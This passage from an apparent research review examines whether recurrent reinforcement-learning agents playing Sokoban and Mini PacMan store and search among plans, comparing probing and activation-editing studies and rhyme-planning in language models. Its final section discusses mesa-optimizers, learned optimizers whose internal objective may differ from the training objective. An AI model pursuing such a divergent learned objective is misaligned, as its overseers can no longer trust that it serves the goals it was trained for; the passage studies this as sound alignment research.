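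After some experimentation, they found two labels that worked better, both limited to the next 16 steps. One records whether the agent will visit a square in that time, and the other also records the direction. A 1×1 probe could predict the visits accurately, and a 3×3 probe did hardly any better. For directions, the 3×3 probe did much better than the 1×1 probe. Bush and colleagues give two possible interpretations:

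- The network marks the squares that the agent will visit but not the directions, and the 3×3 probe infers a direction from which neighbouring squares have marks.
- The network does represent directions, but spreads each one over several neighbouring squares.

The decoded squares mostly formed connected paths that developed over time, as in Sokoban, but the plans differed. The Sokoban agent plans to the end of the episode, while the paths in Mini PacMan often led to something nearby, such as a pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, so their length varied. The network also changed large parts of its plan as it played, and seemed to consider several paths at once. In the slides, Bush and colleagues call this "dynamic-horizon forward-facing" planning. They think the F1 scores were fairly low because a fixed limit of 16 steps only roughly matches what the network plans.

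These results are much weaker than those for Sokoban. Bush and colleagues call them very preliminary, and report no edits to the Mini PacMan network and no test with thinking steps. The probe's success at predicting visits also has a simple alternative explanation. The agent can reach only nearby squares in 16 steps, so a network that represented only the distance to each square would help a probe predict the visits. A 1×1 probe on the raw board doesn't have this information, so a probe on the network's activations would do better even if they contained no plan. Connected paths to a pill are harder to explain by distance alone, but the published examples come from only a few episodes. The obvious next experiment would be to mark a different path to a pill in the network's memory and see whether the agent takes it.

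### What made Sokoban favourable

Several features of the Sokoban experiments probably made a plan easier for the network to learn, easier for researchers to find, or both.

Researchers have varied the layers, the ticks and the memory, but every network they probed was convolutional and kept the layout of the board, so they could guess where it would store a planned push. The agents also saw the whole board. Neither group decoded plans from the flat LSTM or tested an agent that sees only part of the board. Bush and colleagues point out that extending their method to a network that doesn't keep the board's layout would require probing an entire layer at once. They also assume that the network stores its plan in a form that a linear probe can read.

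Sokoban's rules are local and deterministic. A push affects only neighbouring squares and always has the same result, so a small kernel can encode it. Mini PacMan relaxes this condition slightly because the ghosts move and the agent can't fix a whole route in advance, but the agent's own steps are still local and predictable. A version of Sokoban in which pushes sometimes fail would test this condition more directly.

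The Sokoban training set has 900,000 levels. In 2019, Guez and colleagues also trained networks on far fewer levels, but they compared only the scores. Probing such networks would show whether their poorer generalization goes along with poorer plans. Mini PacMan doesn't help with this question because it generates a new maze for each episode.

In Sokoban, one bad push can lose the agent the 10-point bonus, so looking ahead helps. The FAR.AI group varied the penalty for waiting, but not whether the agent could undo a push. If the agent could also pull boxes, it could correct most mistakes by trial and error, and training might reward planning less. In Mini PacMan, getting caught ends the episode, but a wrong turn often wastes only a few steps.

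Because Mini PacMan differs from Sokoban in several of these ways, we can't tell which difference led to shorter and less stable plans. Bush and colleagues say it is an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, an ordinary LSTM, or a network that plays another game might learn a different algorithm.

### Language models

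Language models differ greatly from these agents. They are usually transformers, have no grid, and first learn by predicting text. Researchers can still test them similarly, by reading a future word from the activations and then changing the activations to see whether the word changes.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used linear probes to look for planning in language models writing rhyming couplets. They tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. At the break between the two lines, the probes could decode information about the rhyme that would end the second line, and the signal was stronger in larger models.

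Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In every model except Gemma-3-27B, changing the activations at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Those models used the information at the last word of the first line instead. Gemma-3-27B used what it had stored at the line break, starting at around layer 30. They traced most of this effect to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words.

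Similarly, the FAR.AI agent's next-box probe was fairly accurate, but edits made with it hardly ever worked. The results from DRC(1,1), the FAR.AI ResNet and Mini PacMan may have the same problem, since they rely on probes alone.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examines how far ahead models plan by measuring how much information a model's computation before its first output shares with the tokens it produces later. When models generated text from an artificial grammar, this computation was mainly related to the next few tokens. When they had to find a path, it stayed comparatively informative about later tokens too. So how far ahead a model represents its output seems to depend on the task, much as the DRC's plans were shorter in Mini PacMan than in Sokoban. But shared information is a correlation, like a probe's F1 score, so it can't show that a model uses the information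 to choose its later tokens.

### The comparison with reasoning models

Both groups compare the DRC to language models that reason before they answer. Bush and colleagues see a similarity between the way the DRC drops a blocked route and the way DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained largely by reinforcement learning, sometimes corrects errors in its reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues compare pacing to the way language models improve their answers by using more computation.

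Training by reward led both the DRC and DeepSeek-R1 to do better with more time, but they may not have much else in common. The DRC revises its plan in its memory, while a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1 generates text and then uses it as input. The DRC also started with random weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, which includes many examples of people planning and correcting themselves.

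To show that the analogy holds at the level of mechanism, researchers would first have to find the later steps of a solution in a reasoning model's activations before the model writes them down. They would then have to show that editing those activations changes the later steps in the predicted way, that the stored plan improves while the model reasons, and that blocking this improvement makes its answers worse. They would also have to run the same tests on the model before its reinforcement learning. If it already stored and used plans by then, it would not have learned to do so from reward, unlike the DRC.

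## Whether the network searches among plans

The two groups, which share an author, agree that their networks store plans and act on them. They disagree about whether a network finds its plan by searching, which means generating candidate plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best.

### How the claims have changed

Bush and colleagues find that the Cambridge agent's algorithm strongly resembles a parallel bidirectional search. They are more cautious about whether the agent evaluates its plans, calling the decoded arrows "suggestive" of an evaluative search and writing that the agent "appears to" form a naive plan, evaluate it and adapt it. They also propose that searching from both ends may explain why the DRC could compete in 2019 with networks whose built-in planning only ran forward.

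The FAR.AI group has changed its position on whether the network searches. In an earlier version of their planning paper, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that the evidence "highly suggests that the RNN implements an online search algorithm", although they couldn't rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. They based this conclusion on the network's behaviour, mainly pacing and the benefit of thinking steps, and wrote that their probes gave "very little evidence in favor of search". In the 2025 revision, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not search explicitly.

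When Taufeeque and colleagues revised their channel study, they partly moved away from describing the network as searching. The June 2025 version was titled *Interpreting learned search* and likened the strength of activation in a path channel to a value function. For the December version, they removed "search" from the title and the value function from the abstract, which now describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm".

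The body of the December paper is less cautious than its abstract. In the body, Taufeeque and colleagues still write that the network implements bidirectional search. They also still compare the activations to a Q function (an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state), though they list several ways the comparison fails.

### Several candidates at once

In one level, the FAR.AI box probe first decoded a route down and to the right for a box, and later a different one. So the network can hold different plans at different times. But Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find two plans in the network at the same moment, or a mechanism for choosing between them. A probe for "possible box directions" reached only about 30% accuracy.

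Their main probe was poorly suited to finding rival plans for one box because it could assign only one label to each square. If the network represented both "down" and "right" at a box's square, the map would still show a single arrow.

The path channels don't have this limitation, because each direction has its own channels. In the channel study, on the level with two equally short routes, both routes were active until one suppressed the other. The network can therefore hold two candidate routes at once, at least on a level built for the purpose.

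However, two active directions on one square aren't always alternatives. One may be a later push of a different box, which the network holds in a long-term channel until the first push is over. To count candidates on ordinary levels, researchers would have to separate such cases from real alternatives, and neither group reports such a count.

### Evaluating predicted outcomes

If the network compared plans by their expected reward, its activations might contain a separate value for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for values by training linear probes to predict the critic's output. They scored the probes by the share of variance explained, which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always guessing the average.

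A global probe, which reads a layer's activations on all squares, explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, depending on the layer. The critic gives only one number for the current position, so this result doesn't show that the network evaluates rival plans. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe probably counts indirectly how many squares the agent will step on.

A count of the remaining steps is nearly enough to work out the value. If the agent will finish the level in $n$ steps, and we ignore the points for placing individual boxes, the value is about

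$$V(n) = 10 \times 0.97^n - 0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.97^n}{0.03}$$

This gives 6.50 for 10 steps, 3.92 for 20 and 2.01 for 30. A probe could estimate these values by adding up the marked squares, without using their positions. Probes that received only each channel's average over the board still explained 95.2% to 99.5% of the variance.

Probes that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2% of the variance. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected the probes' outputs for signs that different plans had different values, but found none.

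This is only weak evidence against search. The probes were trained to predict the critic's value estimate for the whole position, which is the same on every square, so nothing in their training taught them to assign different values to competing routes. They probably did as well as they did because pool-and-inject sends averages over the whole board to every square.

A better test would be to force the agent along each of two routes, record the returns, and train a probe to predict each return from the early activations along that route. If the probe succeeded, and editing its output changed which route the agent took, this would be strong evidence that the network evaluates candidate plans.

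Another experiment gives some idea of where such values could be. Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of a group of channels to zero, then recomputed them from the picture and the other channels, so the group could not carry over information from earlier steps.

| Channels erased | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% (±2.8) |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% (±2.4) |
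| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% (±1.9) |

If the network keeps a lasting record of how good its candidate plans are, most of that record is probably in the path channels. The experiment would miss values that the network recomputes at every step.

The best evidence that the network evaluates plans is that it erases blocked paths. In the 20×20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, the network extended a possible path for the box until it reached a wall, and changed an earlier choice as a result, all before the agent had pushed the box that way. This is evaluation by predicted outcome, but it covers only whether the route is open, not what the rest of the level will look like after the push.

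### Selecting the best

The competition between directions is a form of selection, and the activations it acts on affect behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box-movement channels to make the agent take a different action, and succeeded in 86.3% of 10,000 transitions.

It's less clear that the network selects the best route, since the winner is usually the one that connects first.

The Cambridge agent's network sometimes replaced a complete route with a longer one when the agent couldn't have followed the first, so the order of arrival can't be the whole rule, at least in that agent.

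An agent that chooses the first route to reach the goal may still be searching. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest textbook methods, extends every path one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. If all steps count equally, this path is the shortest, so the program doesn't need to compare scores. The FAR.AI agent finds short routes in a similar way, but less reliably, because its paths grow more readily in straight lines than around corners. Breadth-first search also records where it has been, which guarantees that it finds a route if there is one, but nobody has found such a record in the network.

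### Thinking time and A*

Another test for search is whether the network needs more time on levels where a search program does more work. Taufeeque and colleagues used A*, which repeatedly expands the position with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. Expanding a position means generating the positions one move away. They estimated the moves remaining by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. A* took between a few seconds and 15 minutes to solve each level on a single processor.

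According to the paper's text, the number of thinking steps the network needed did not correlate with the number of positions A* expanded. But according to a figure caption, the two numbers were weakly correlated "toward the end", and the correlation was weak because the network and A* use different heuristics.

That explanation is plausible because the A* estimate ignores walls and deadlocks. A box stuck against a wall one row above its target gets a low estimate, even though the agent can never push it down. A* may therefore expand many unsolvable positions that a trained network would avoid. The estimate also allows several boxes to share one target, so it is often too low on levels where several boxes are closest to the same target.

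The result is better evidence about what kind of search the network could be running. Sixteen thinking steps give the network only 48 ticks, while a program that runs for minutes expands far more positions, so the network can't be examining the same positions one at a time.

If the network extends many paths in parallel, the time it needs should depend on their length, not their number. The earlier finding that levels needing more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions is consistent with this, but also with a network that extends a single path without considering alternatives.

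### The case for search over pieces of path

In an appendix to the channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues describe how well-known search programs fill the four roles they consider essential to search. The table compares two of these programs with what the researchers found in the FAR.AI agent.

| Role | A* | AlphaZero | FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing states | Whole positions | Whole positions | Directions on squares, with each box treated separately |
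| Transition model | Exact rules | Exact rules | Extension kernels and negative values at obstacles |
| Deciding what to extend | Moves so far plus estimated moves left | A formula that combines estimated values with a policy's preferences | Open ends of paths, straight on before turning |
| Choosing a plan | Length of the complete path | Estimated values passed back from later positions | Competition between activations |

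Every row of the table has an entry for the network. A programmer who wrote code to extend partial paths, abandon blocked ones and try another branch would probably call it a search with backtracking.

The network could be searching even though it doesn't represent whole future positions. The definition of search that Taufeeque and colleagues use allows partial plans, and a route for one box is a partial plan. A search also doesn't have to be good. A program that searched for each box's route separately would still be searching, even though it would fail on many Sokoban levels.

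### The case for repairing a single plan

On the other reading, the network keeps one plan and adjusts it square by square with local rules. The competition then occurs because two directions received support on the same square, and the negative values only withdraw support from a path. The network does not need to treat either route as a whole or predict its consequences.

This interpretation more easily explains why waiting sometimes makes the agent fail a level, and why the agent can push two boxes on and off the same target indefinitely.

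There is also little evidence that the network represents competing routes. The clearest case is a level with two equally good routes, which can't show whether the network selects better routes over worse ones. To show this, researchers would need levels where the network represents two routes at once and one leads to a worse result.

Many search algorithms also consist of local rules, which weakens this reading. Breadth-first search on a grid, for example, needs only a rule for spreading from each square to its neighbours. So even if every update is local, the network may still be searching.

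### Which parts of the dispute an experiment could settle

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Bush and colleagues count avoiding or improving a bad plan as evidence of evaluation, and both networks do this. Taufeeque and colleagues' definition requires the network to select the plan with the highest value, and nobody has found values that rank complete plans. More pictures of changing arrows would not resolve the disagreement, since both groups already agree that the arrows change.

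However search is defined, researchers could test whether a distant consequence can determine which route the network chooses. They could build levels in which a box has two open routes and the more direct one would later block a different box. They could then edit the starting state so that both routes are complete and equally strong, much as Taufeeque and colleagues did with unfinished routes.

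If the network compares outcomes, it should choose the harmless route even after researchers rotate the level or change the route lengths. If it follows local rules, its choice should depend on direction and activation strength, and any correction should come only when the conflict reaches the squares involved.

Researchers could also test how the number of ticks the network needs depends on the number of alternatives, by adding dead ends that look promising while keeping the solution the same length. The network should need more ticks with each dead end if it tries branches one after another, but about the same number if it extends them all in parallel. This test would be easier to interpret than the A* comparison because it changes one source of difficulty at a time.

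### What this implies for mesa-optimization

Whether the network searches also matters for AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. By their definition, the model must search internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They worried that this objective might differ from the one used in training.

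The Sokoban evidence mostly concerns the first half of the definition, internal search. The second half requires an explicit objective, and none of the three candidates clearly qualifies.

The critic's estimate is an explicit number that predicts reward. But the network computes it after the last tick and does not feed it back into the recurrent layers, so the estimate can't guide how the network builds a plan. The layers contain enough information to predict the estimate, but that information may be little more than a count of planned steps.

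Taufeeque and colleagues point to the path channels as a learned value function. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and present the network as an example. However, they describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning, which is a looser definition than one that requires an explicit objective. In the path channels, the same activation marks a planned move and determines how well that move competes, so it is hard to separate an objective from the plan it is supposed to score.

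Taufeeque and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features without being told which features to look for. The features they could interpret, all of which were already present in individual channels, included the target squares, the boxes and targets still unsolved, and the targets already filled. These features come closest to representing a goal, since they mark where boxes should go and what remains to be done. But they describe the board, and a network could use them to start and stop paths without ranking outcomes.

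Nobody has located a separate objective in either network. One test would be to write a false target into the FAR.AI agent's memory on an empty square. If the agent pushed a box there and left it, this would show that a represented goal directs its planning, but not that the network scores plans. To test for scoring, one could train an agent on levels where some targets are worth more than others, look for where the network stores these values, and check whether editing them changes which target the agent chooses.

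The maze-solving network from the same line of research raises a similar problem. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls that network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points in a maze, but describes its range of goals as too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban agent handles several boxes that can get in each other's way, but its possible goals are nearly as limited, because the task in every level is to bring boxes to targets.

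Taufeeque and colleagues report one difference between the training reward and what they call the learned value function. The reward penalizes every step, while the path activations don't seem to reflect a route's length. Someone who inferred the agent's goals from the activations alone would therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't prefer shorter solutions.
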